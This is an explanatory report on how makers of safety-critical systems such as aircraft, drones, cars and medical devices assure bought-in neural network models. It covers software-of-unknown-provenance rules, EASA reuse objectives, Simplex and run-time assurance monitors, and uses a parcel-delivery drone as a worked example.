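# Trusted and untrusted AI components in safety-critical systems, and the auditing of third-party models

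## What makes a component trusted, and what a third-party model is made of

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft, cars, infusion pumps and chemical plants. The makers of these systems have always bought parts from other companies, and for some decades those parts have included software. Now they also buy or download neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Another company has usually trained the network, often for a different purpose. A maker who builds such a network into a product has to be able to justify relying on it, and engineers disagree about what would count as a good justification.

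Some of the disagreement is about words. "Trusted" causes the most confusion because its technical meaning is close to the opposite of how most people understand it.

### Trusted is not a compliment

In computer security, calling a component trusted means only that something else depends on it, whereas in ordinary speech it is praise. In the early usage, as Gollmann (2006) puts it in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, trusted components are "those that can hurt you". Security engineers in the 1980s used a separate word, "trustworthy", for components that came with evidence that they would not do harm. Even specialists mix the two senses. Gollmann found that the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, switched from one to the other within a single glossary entry.

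The same distinction applies to safety. A component is trusted if the system's safety depends on it, so that its failure can cause harm, whether or not it deserves that reliance. A component is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will do what the system relies on it to do. A component is untrusted if something else in the system checks or limits its output, so that the output does not cause harm even when it is wrong.

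So "trusted" and "untrusted" describe how somebody arranged a system, while "trustworthy" describes the state of the evidence. Take a program that works out drug doses for a hospital pump. If a pharmacist recalculates every dose, the program is untrusted, however good it is. On the day the hospital stops recalculating, the program becomes trusted, although not a line of it has changed and nobody has learned anything new about it. (Research on overseeing AI agents also calls models "trusted" and "untrusted", but there the question is whether a model might act against its overseers.)

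*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". The builder may accept the dependence in a contract, without thinking about it, or unwillingly because there is no alternative. The paper suggests measuring how much system A trusts component B by how many of B's possible failures A's designers made no provision for. This test is handy because it requires only the design, not a survey of what anyone believes. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, instead treats trust as a belief, which people may hold whether or not the thing they trust is trustworthy. It bases how trustworthy a component must be on the worst effect of its failure.

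It makes sense to have few trusted parts if they are the ones that can do damage. The US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria defined the "trusted computing base" as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of machinery that security depends on, set apart from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. For example, a program can fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted storage server, because a short routine then checks the signature and will reject the message if the server has altered it. The trusted computing base includes the routine and the keys but not the server. A broken server can still cause the system to refuse access that it should have granted, but it must never cause the system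 to grant access that it should have refused. The paper calls a system with this property "fail-secure".

Where the trusted part ends is harder to settle than this suggests. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a machine runs. It goes in steps:

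1. Thompson altered the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, the result would also accept a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. He added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both alterations into the copy.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

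After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, yet every compiler built from the clean source still inserted the secret password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could equally have picked an assembler, a loader or the microcode inside a chip, and that the lower the level, the harder the fault is to find.

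Taken literally, Thompson's moral rules out nearly all computing, and it proved too strong for compilers. David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation, which is to build the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler as well and compare the results. This works only if the source code is available and the build gives the same result every time. But Thompson was still right that reading a component's source is poor evidence about the component if nobody has checked the trusted tools between the source and the machine.

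### Software of unknown provenance

Safety engineers faced a milder version of the problem, in which the supplier is honest but the paperwork is missing. Their term is SOUP, "software of unknown provenance" (or "uncertain pedigree"), meaning existing software whose developers did not build it for the present use or did not keep adequate records of how they built it. SOUP may still be excellent software. A related term, COTS, "commercial off-the-shelf", describes how the buyer obtained the software, not what the buyer knows about it. A commercial part is not SOUP if its developers built it for the present use and kept adequate records. A COTS model is a ready-trained model that a maker buys or downloads instead of developing it for the system, and most COTS models are also SOUP.

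There is even an argument that it should be. It comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, which summarises a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Software that many people use gets its faults reported and repaired, and under the reliability theory they rely on, the mean time to failure after a total usage time t is, at worst,

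MTTF(t) ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

where e is about 2.718, N is the number of faults at first release, and d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before somebody fixes it. Suppose a program started with 100 faults, its developers fix each one at the first failure, and its users have run it for 1,000 years between them. The bound is then about 27 years between failures. Now suppose that a new version adds ten faults and has only ten years of use behind it. The bound drops below 2.7 years. So long use helps a stable product, and does much less for one that keeps changing.

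This argument may not extend far to neural networks, because it assumes that developers can repair one fault without changing the rest of the program. Retraining a network changes many of its weights at once, so a retrained network probably resembles the new version more than the repaired one.

Bishop and colleagues say that even reliable SOUP is hard to assure, because it usually comes as a black box with thin design documents and extra functions the buyer didn't ask for. How much assurance the buyer needs depends on the integrity level, which rises with the severity of what a failure could do. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Bishop and colleagues give the example of DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. Its developers had to justify it to SIL 2, which allows a dangerous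 answer in between one in a hundred and one in a thousand consultations. The medical software standard IEC 62304 instead uses three classes, from A, where no unacceptable risk remains, to C, where death or serious injury is possible. It applies the idea of an untrusted component by counting protections outside the software before assigning the class, so a good external safeguard can lower the class.

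At the higher levels, assessors may consider some kinds of evidence indispensable, and Bishop and colleagues name source code analysis as one. The rules for accepting such parts vary by industry, but this requirement is hard to meet for any neural network, whether bought or built in-house.

### Why nobody can trace a network's behaviour to a line of code

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A colour image, for example, goes in as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (such as setting negative results to zero) and passes the results on. The last layer's output is the network's answer. A network may have millions or billions of weights, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

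Nobody chooses them by hand. In the commonest kind of training, people collect n examples, each an input x with the right answer y. The computer runs the network f with its current weights w on the examples and works out an average error, the loss:

L(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x; w), y)

Here ℓ measures how far one output is from the right answer. The computer then calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size. It repeats this many thousands of times, in practice using a small batch of examples each time. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that have already been trained and uses a smaller set of examples for a new task. When the network is in use, the weights normally stay fixed. Software called an inference engine loads them and computes the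 outputs on given hardware.

In conventional safety work, an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and each line back to a requirement. A neural network's code, however, is generic. The same routines run whether the network looks for pedestrians or tumours. The weights determine its behaviour, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US scientific advisory body, accepts that requirements tracing and code analysis may not be enough for learned components. Even writing the requirement is difficult, because it is not clear how anyone would specify, in terms of pixels, that a picture contains a car.

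In practice, the training data serves as the specification, and as the National Academies point out, such a specification is always incomplete. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has over 360,000 digits, while a training set might hold a few million images. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples will get a response between their two answers. Sometimes the network has learned something else, as when researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

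In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) treats this as a change in the kind of assurance available. She describes the results of generative AI, in Leslie Valiant's phrase, as "probably approximately correct", so any assurance about them can only be probabilistic. The same holds for a vision model. Safety engineers already work with probabilities, such as SIL 2, so this cannot be the whole difficulty. The bigger problem is that a measured error rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that are trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, where their errors increase.

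### A drone and its detector

Suppose a company builds a drone that delivers parcels over a town. If a motor fails or the battery runs low, the drone has to land within a minute or two. A camera films the ground, a detector marks the patches that are free of people, vehicles and water, and the flight controller steers for the nearest one. The company bought the detector from a supplier, which had downloaded a general vision model from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models, and fine-tuned it on aerial photographs. The detector runs on an inference library from the company that made the drone's chip.

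If the drone's controller lands wherever the detector reports clear ground, the detector is trusted. So is everything the detector depends on, including the labels on the supplier's photographs, because a mistake in any of these can bring the drone down on somebody. The National Academies say that learned perception will never be perfect. They cite poor light, rain, fog, smoke, gaps in the training data, rare situations and wrong labels, all of which apply to a drone.

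The obvious remedy is to put a check behind the detector so that it no longer has to be trusted, but the analogy with computer security is weaker here. A file server can refuse a doubtful request without serious harm, whereas a drone with a dying battery has to land. Lampson and colleagues reasonably set availability aside in their paper, but for a drone it is a large part of the safety problem.

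What the drone maker can find out about the detector, and who could alter it, differs from part to part.

| Part | What the drone maker can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | For the base model, often no more than a description; for the fine-tuning, whatever the contract with the supplier provides | The model's developer, the supplier, and anyone who can edit the web pages or archives they collect from |
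| Base weights | Every number, but not what the numbers do | The developer, or whoever controls the account on the hub |
| Fine-tuned weights | Every number, unless the supplier encrypts them | The supplier, with each new version |
| Model file | Every byte: the weights, the layout of the layers and, in some formats, code that runs on loading | Anyone who handles the file on its way to the drone |
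| Inference engine | The source code if it is open, otherwise only a binary | The chip maker, with each update |
| Remote service, in place of all the above | Only the answers to its own queries | The provider, at any time, perhaps without notice |

The drone could hardly use a remote service for an emergency landing, because a failed radio link may have caused the emergency, but its maker might well use one to plan routes.

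Weights are easy to overlook in such a list because they look like data rather than software. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion. In her paraphrase, the company's first analysis was that it had validated the code in February and had released only data since then. A drone maker that repeats its tests when the code changes, but not when the weights change, risks the same kind of accident, and the weights matter more than a configuration file.

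The buyer also needs information that the model's parts do not contain. Developers often publish a model card, a short standard description of a model. *Enhancing software product lines with machine learning components* (2025) proposes one for engineers who have to choose and integrate third-party models without being data scientists, with entries for integration effort and required memory. Such a card helps, but it is the developer's own account, and the buyer cannot check most of it against the weights. Parts that work well separately can also be incompatible. Shaw cites a 1995 report by Garlan and colleagues, who tried to build a system from components designed for reuse and found that several were each designed to control the program's main loop. In the drone, the supplier might have trained the detector on images that store the red channel first, while the camera software delivers blue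 first. The software would keep running, but the detector would get worse at detecting people. NIST warns against inferring the trustworthiness of an assembly from that of its parts, even from that of the weakest one.

There are five main positions on what the drone maker should do about all this:

- Qualify the model, by collecting enough evidence about it to show that it is trustworthy for this job.
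- Distrust the model, and have something simpler check its output and limit what it can do.
- Trace the data and the weights to their source, and refuse a model without a verifiable history.
- Bring in outside auditors, and give them access to the model's internals.
- Use only models that people can read.

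## The case for qualifying a bought-in model with evidence

Makers of safety-critical systems justify using ordinary bought-in software, such as operating systems and communication libraries, by qualifying it. They state what the component has to do and collect evidence that it does it, and an assessor decides whether the evidence is strong enough given the harm a failure could cause. Standards bodies and many certification engineers want to treat third-party models the same way. They hold that it does not matter in principle who trained a model, and that a third-party model with extensive evidence is better than an in-house model with none.

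Supporters of qualifying a bought-in model with evidence also don't think anyone has to explain every weight. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on the standard they are drafting for learned components. It describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and it treats safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds.

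A model needs more evidence when more depends on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of civil aviation authorities that the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A software tool may not need qualification at all if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, because qualification is for trusted components.

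### Learning assurance and the three reuse objectives

EASA sets out this position in detail in a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), which is guidance without legal force. Its main idea is learning assurance, the planned and documented activities that justify confidence in a trained model. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so the developer instead shows that the data were suitable, the training was controlled, and the model works on data it was not trained on.

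All of this refers to an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a landing detector, the domain might cover height, light, weather and type of ground. The developer defines the domain, collects data that cover it, sets some aside for testing, trains the model and tests it, then converts the model into the form that will run on the real hardware and tests it again.

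A maker who buys a finished model took no part in its training. The concept paper addresses this in a section on reuse, which adds three objectives, RU-01 to RU-03.

RU-01 is an impact assessment, which the maker carries out before building the model into anything. It has six parts. For the delivery drone that has to find clear ground in an emergency, they might come out like this:

| Part of RU-01 | What the drone maker has to find out |
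|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Whether the supplier trained the detector to mark clear ground, or only to count people and cars in photographs |
| Operating conditions | Whether the supplier's photographs include dusk, snow and the heights the drone will look down from |
| Performance | How often the detector misses a person, which an average accuracy figure does not reveal |
| Documents | Whether records exist of the fine-tuning, and of anything about the base model beyond its model card |
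| Licence | Whether the base model's licence allows commercial use |
| Development level | How much harm a wrong answer could do, and so how rigorous the evidence must be |

Any of these could stop the purchase. The operating conditions are the most likely to do so, because a model that works in one domain may do badly in another, and the supplier had no reason to collect images of this town in winter.

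RU-02 is a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the requirements and architecture of the component it will go into. If the drone's detector has no output for water, the maker has to add something or buy a different model, however accurately the detector finds people. The model must also be fast enough. A detector that needs ten seconds for each picture may be useless to a drone with one minute of flight time left, even if it is otherwise excellent.

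Under RU-03, the maker has to analyse functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. Many public detectors can label the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a popular collection of training photographs, including giraffes and toothbrushes. If the drone's detector still has outputs for such objects, the maker should disconnect them so that no later software can act on them.

These objectives clearly derive from DO-178C, the standard for conventional aircraft software, which has rules for reusing previously developed software and for "deactivated code", meaning code that is in the program but that the aircraft should never run. The developer has to show that nothing can switch this code on by accident. It is doubtful that the same idea works for model weights, as the problems with general-purpose models will show.

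### What the supplier's documents can cover

The work remaining after RU-01 to RU-03 depends on the form in which the model is supplied. EASA distinguishes two categories of COTS model. A category 1 model must still be converted to run on the target hardware. A category 2 model comes in a form that already runs, such as a software library, which the supplier has verified on a target platform. The drone's detector belongs to category 1 if the drone maker converts the supplier's weights for the chip maker's inference library. It would belong to category 2 if the supplier sold the detector and library as one package, verified on that chip.

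A maker who trains a bought-in model further has to provide more evidence. This training is called transfer learning, and its usual form is fine-tuning.

| Work | COTS category 1 | COTS category 2 | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operating conditions | Maker does it | Maker does it | Maker does it |
| Data | Test set only | Test set only | Training, validation and test sets |
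| Evidence about the training | Supplier's documents, if sufficient | Supplier's documents, if sufficient | Maker provides it |
| Tests of the trained model before conversion | Maker does them | Not needed | Maker does them |
| Conversion for the hardware | Maker does it | Not needed | Maker does it |
| Tests of the model in its running form | Maker does them | Maker does them | Maker does them |

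The third row contains the important concession. Much of learning assurance concerns work done before the buyer acquired the model: which tools the developer trained with, how the training turned out, how much worse the model should perform on new data, and whether the learning procedure gives stable results. The buyer may take credit for these objectives from the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is not good enough, the objectives apply to the buyer.

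Even for a category 2 model, the buyer still has to collect, label and check a test set that covers its own operating conditions. A supplier's benchmark score can't replace this. The buyer also has to keep track of the exact version of the model and its accompanying documents, because evidence about version 3 supports few conclusions about version 4.

Under the transfer learning column, the drone maker would have to meet nearly every objective in full if it had fine-tuned the base model itself. Oddly, because it bought the fine-tuned model from a supplier, it can, on a literal reading, treat the detector as a COTS model and rely on the supplier's records. That is defensible if the supplier did the same work and recorded it, and if someone at the drone company reads the records. Even the stricter rules cover the base model only in part. They call for attention to its version, documents and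 quality assurance, but their data objectives apply to the new training data, so the web pictures used to train the base model could remain unknown.

The maker may also need new evidence after approval. Under EASA's scheme, flying over a second town, for example, is a change of installation. The maker has to revisit the limits of the operating conditions, gather and label new data, and repeat the tests, but can keep the earlier evidence on the model's architecture and training requirements. Making the detector recognise livestock as well is a change of application, and every objective applies again. The scheme also covers changes to the development tools and to the hardware and software the model runs on.

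### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the formal rulemaking started from Issue 02, so the reuse objectives are the likely starting point for whatever becomes law. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

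The proposal is as cautious as the concept paper. In statements quoted in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in service. Developers can update a model offline through a controlled, documented change. A buyer could therefore hardly meet such a rule with a remote model that its provider changes without notice, however well the model performed when tested.

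Pilots' representatives and EASA disagree about whether evidence of a system's good behaviour can ever replace an understanding of how it works. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety systems and air traffic control. EASA requires explanations suited to each user's needs, but does not require that a person be able to follow the whole computation.

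EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. It extends Issue 02 to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit statements of knowledge; and "advanced automation", where the person is at a distance or absent. Issue 02 and the first rule proposal cover systems that assist people or work with them, so a drone that picks its own landing site with nobody watching probably counts as advanced automation. In *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the blogger mefby interprets the draft's introduction as cautiously allowing off-the-shelf models, even large language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance evaluation.

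Companies will also want an industry standard that sets out how to satisfy the regulator. ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do this. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, regulators are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, so a company that follows the standard would meet the rules. But the standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot in August 2025, and aimed to publish in June 2026. That June, workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year instead. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

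The draft first edition that SAE International and EUROCAE presented covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. The presentation does not mention pretrained models, and it puts information security out of scope. Security matters more for a downloaded model than for one built in-house, because a stranger may have tampered with the download. The working group plans a separate report on security.

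Companies also may not use the draft for any component above development assurance level C. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. By the usual definitions for passenger aircraft, a failure that could kill somebody belongs above C. The rules for drones grade risk differently, so the comparison is loose, but a detector whose failure alone could bring a drone down on a pedestrian looks like a poor candidate. The drone's maker would have to redesign it so that less depends on the detector.

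American practice is less systematic. The Federal Aviation Administration decides what evidence is needed for each application and leaves general standards for later. NASA recommends that its projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case. Its guidance explicitly includes fine-tuned and open-weight models.

### Medical devices and cars

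The medical software standard, IEC 62304, is older than any of this and was never about neural networks, but it has firm rules for SOUP. A manufacturer that builds SOUP into a device in class B or C, where a failure could injure someone, has to do the following:

- specify what the device needs from the SOUP, how well the SOUP must do it, and what hardware and software it needs to run
- work out how a failure or an unexpected result could lead to harm
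- check the supplier's published list of known faults for anything dangerous
- record the SOUP's name, its manufacturer and the exact version
- plan for upgrades, patches and the end of support.

A manufacturer that uses software of unknown provenance (SOUP) does not have to reconstruct how the supplier designed or wrote it. In *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, Stirbu and colleagues (2021) start from this exemption and consider what would follow if SOUP also included models. They propose practical ways to manage third-party models within regulated development.

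Most of the duties that apply to ordinary software carry over to models. A manufacturer can specify how many tumours a scan-reading model may miss, and can record exactly which file of weights it used. The list of known faults is harder to carry over. If a dose calculator crashes when the patient's weight is left blank, an engineer can reproduce the fault and work around it. A network's faults are mostly error rates that vary between groups of patients, and a supplier that never tested on children has no error rate for them to list. An empty list may therefore reflect missing tests rather than a lack of faults.

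The SOUP route gives the model's history much less weight than learning assurance does. IEC 62304 alone would not stop a manufacturer from using a downloaded network without knowing what it was trained on. This is realistic about what buyers can know, but it means the argument depends almost entirely on the manufacturer's own tests and the safeguards around the software.

Car makers have two routes under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. One is component qualification, for existing software that was not developed to the standard. The car maker specifies the component's requirements, interfaces, known faults and behaviour under abnormal conditions, then tests the component against this specification. For ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four levels, the maker also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Coverage is nearly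 useless for a neural network, because a single photograph may exercise almost all the code while revealing almost nothing about the weights. Qualification is also meant for software that the maker reuses unchanged, so it is not meant for a model that the maker fine-tunes.

The other route is the safety element out of context, in which a supplier follows the standard from the start without knowing which vehicle the part will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle, such as its speed and other sensors, and develops the part to suit them. The car maker then checks that the assumptions hold in the actual car. This route seems more promising for bought-in models because the supplier, who has the training data, also produces the evidence.

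ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, and a network that fails to detect a cyclist may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts automotive safety practice to AI and calls for an argument supported by evidence on the data, training, tests and monitoring during use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for guidance that is not yet a full standard. ELISA also lists a draft for AI in functional safety generally, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools.

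### When the supplier's documents are missing

A buyer can take credit from the supplier's documents only if they exist. SOUP normally comes with little documentation, and a model on a public hub may come with only a model card. EASA's answer is that the objectives then fall on the buyer, which is strict but partly impossible to carry out. A buyer can measure a detector's errors, but it cannot work out from the weights which photographs the supplier threw away, who checked the labels, or whether a second training run would have produced much the same detector. These details matter because, as EASA itself says, a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

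Defenders of qualification have several replies, and they are not equally good.

One option is reverse engineering. EASA allows it when a maker wants to raise an already developed model to a stricter level and finds that records are missing or inadequate. DO-178C has nearly the same provision for old software, where it makes sense because an engineer can read a program and write down its design. Reverse engineering recovers less from a model. An engineer can see from the file how the layers fit together and can test how the model performs in blur or fog, but nobody can reconstruct a labelling procedure from weights. Reverse engineering therefore cannot supply the evidence most specific to learning assurance.

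A better reply is that the drone maker can buy the evidence along with the model. It can require the supplier by contract to hand over its training records, its data or at least its test results, and can go elsewhere if the supplier refuses. The car industry's out-of-context route shows that suppliers will produce such files when their customers insist. Evidence about the base model is the hardest to get, because its developer may have released it on a public hub and has no obligation to the drone maker. Disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act may help a little.

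The drone maker could also train the model further on data it controls. It would then have good records for the last stage of training, but still none for the base model.

The remaining option is to test harder. If a detector performs well on a large, carefully chosen test set that the buyer built, perhaps its history does not matter much. This is the strongest reply for modest levels of risk, and the medical route more or less relies on it. It gets weaker as the stakes rise, because tests sample only a tiny share of possible inputs and may miss rare or deliberately hidden faults. The evidence for qualifying an undocumented model from a hub is therefore limited to test results and whatever the buyer can infer from the file. That might be enough for a program that sorts maintenance reports, but probably not for the drone's only means of finding a safe landing place.

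### When a model does more than the buyer needs

RU-03 raises a different difficulty, because the same weights in a network may serve dozens of functions. In a conventional program, an unused function is a particular stretch of code, and an engineer can show that nothing calls it. The drone maker can disconnect its network's output for giraffes, but whatever the network learned in order to recognise giraffes is still in the layers it uses to recognise people.

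A model's unused abilities can interfere with the task it is used for. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes an experiment on CLIP, a general vision model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned some ability to read, which interfered with a task that didn't involve reading. A drone detector built on such a model might respond to words painted on a roof, and its maker would have no separate reading module to switch off.

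Deactivation has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, the maker ensures that no unwanted output can reach the rest of the system. The maker of a detector can do this by removing outputs and fixing the format of those that remain. In the strong sense, which DO-178C uses, the unwanted function plays no part in the computation, and nobody can currently show this for a large general-purpose network. EASA asks the maker to analyse the unused functions and "prepare the deactivation", but does not define deactivation for weights, which leaves room for the weak sense. Under that reading, RU-03 is still useful but gives less protection than the requirement it derives from.

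The maker can reduce the problem by choosing a smaller model. A detector trained only on aerial photographs has fewer unneeded abilities than a model that can also write poems, so its test set can cover more of what it can do. However, general models often handle unusual scenes better because they were trained on more varied data.

Some researchers who want to use the largest models in safety-critical systems no longer ask for the model itself to be qualified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends keeping foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses, as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". It argues that trustworthy deployment need not wait for full verification of an unrestricted model. The evidence should instead cover the boundaries around the model, such as explicit contracts for what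 it may output and run-time checks that can overrule it. Engineers can qualify those parts in the ordinary way because people wrote them to a specification.

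## The case for distrusting the model and limiting what it can do

Engineers who take this position assume that an opaque model will sometimes be badly wrong, whoever trained it and however well it did in tests. They want the model to be untrusted, which means designing the system so that a wrong answer does no harm. They concentrate on gathering evidence about the parts that prevent the harm, which are small enough to check. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that a learned component "may still contain surprises", but that the architecture around it keeps them from affecting safety.

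This approach appeals to a maker who buys models because missing training records matter much less if nothing depends on the model being right. But the maker needs a simpler part that can check the model, and whether one exists depends heavily on what the model is for.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1998. The system normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can verify. Its backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified, though it performs less well. Switching logic selects which controller runs the system.

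Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program for sorting lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, and they also have a fast program that they cannot verify. They can still use the fast one:

1. The fast program may rearrange the list only through a verified routine, which does not let it add, change or delete items.
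2. A timer stops it if it takes longer than its developers promised.
3. A short check runs through the result once to see whether it is in order.
4. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

The answer is then always correct, whatever the fast program does. It would be correct even if the "fast program" were a person.

Sorting is an unusually easy case because an answer is much easier to check than to find. In flight control, nobody can tell in a fraction of a second whether a rudder command was the best one available. Sha's switching logic instead checks whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after the command, where the simple controller could take over safely. It rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside the margin and accepts all others. The complex controller can still fly badly, but it can't put the aircraft into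 an unrecoverable state.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

A second controller doesn't help much if it is as complicated as the first. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's argument, from a 2001 article, that the key to reliability is a simple and reliable core, and that splitting a development budget between several versions can make a system less reliable.

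### Run-time assurance

The standards body ASTM International has turned this approach into an aviation standard, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the term run-time assurance, meaning that checks during flight supply some of the assurance that would otherwise have to come from the way developers built the part. The untrusted part is called the complex function. It can be anything that nobody developed to accepted aviation practice, including a neural network or an off-the-shelf product whose source code the maker cannot get. The designer surrounds it with four parts that do have to meet the normal standards:

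- An input manager checks incoming data. It would mark a compass heading of 400 degrees as invalid, for example, and it compares independent measurements to see whether they are consistent.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both.
- A recovery function can keep the aircraft safe without the complex function.
- A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function, as the monitor directs.

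The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches its safe limits, because recovery takes time. If a drone is sinking at 3 metres per second and its recovery function needs two seconds to take effect, the monitor has to leave at least 6 metres of height plus the drone's stopping distance.

US Air Force F-16s already carry a system that fits this pattern, although the complex function is the pilot. The pilot can fly as low as he or she likes until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. ASTM treats the pilot as an unassured function, even though pilots are licensed, because a pilot may be disoriented or unconscious.

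The standard also has a rule about where a designer may use such a system. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets in which each monitor works, the system's coverage is

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

At every point, at least one monitor must be able to detect trouble and at least one recovery function must be able to deal with it. If a drone's only recovery function can reach a known field from up to 2 kilometres away, and its only monitor works only in daylight, the drone may fly only by day and within 2 kilometres of the field.

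Limiting the model does not remove the need for evidence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the surrounding parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a failure of the model could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach aviation's strictest level. The advantage is that engineers can qualify these parts in the ordinary way.

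ASTM also wants makers to be able to upgrade the complex function without repeating most of the certification. This is a big advantage over learning assurance, which requires new evidence for each new version of a model. But the advantage holds only if the monitor works equally well with the new version, which may make kinds of mistakes that the old one did not.

### Keeping the fault in its own compartment

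The monitor also has to keep working whatever goes wrong in the model. A faulty inference engine might overwrite the monitor's memory, use up all the processor time or flood the link between them with data. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

Engineers limit what software can do by partitioning it. Each piece gets its own area of memory, a guaranteed share of processor time and a few fixed channels for communicating with the rest, and the hardware or operating system enforces these limits. Bishop and colleagues recommend partitioning for SOUP, along with several other defences. A wrapper lets the rest of the system use only chosen features of a component and can check its results. A watchdog detects when software has locked up, and an external interlock limits the consequences whatever the software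 does.

For the delivery drone, the monitor and the recovery function should probably run on a separate small processor. The chip maker may supply the inference engine only as a binary, and some model files contain code that runs when they are loaded, so neither should share memory with the parts that keep the drone safe. Partitioning does not stop a wrong answer that arrives through a permitted channel, on time and in the right format, so only the monitor can catch that kind of error.

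### How good the monitor has to be

Suppose a model makes dangerous errors at a rate of r per hour, the monitor catches a fraction c of them, and the recovery function always works. The rate of dangerous errors that get through is

r(1 − c)

If r is 0.001 (one error in 1,000 hours) and the target is 0.0000001 (one in ten million hours), then c must be 0.9999, so the monitor can miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000. If the model were ten times worse, the monitor could miss only one in 100,000. This is a good reason for ASTM's warning not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

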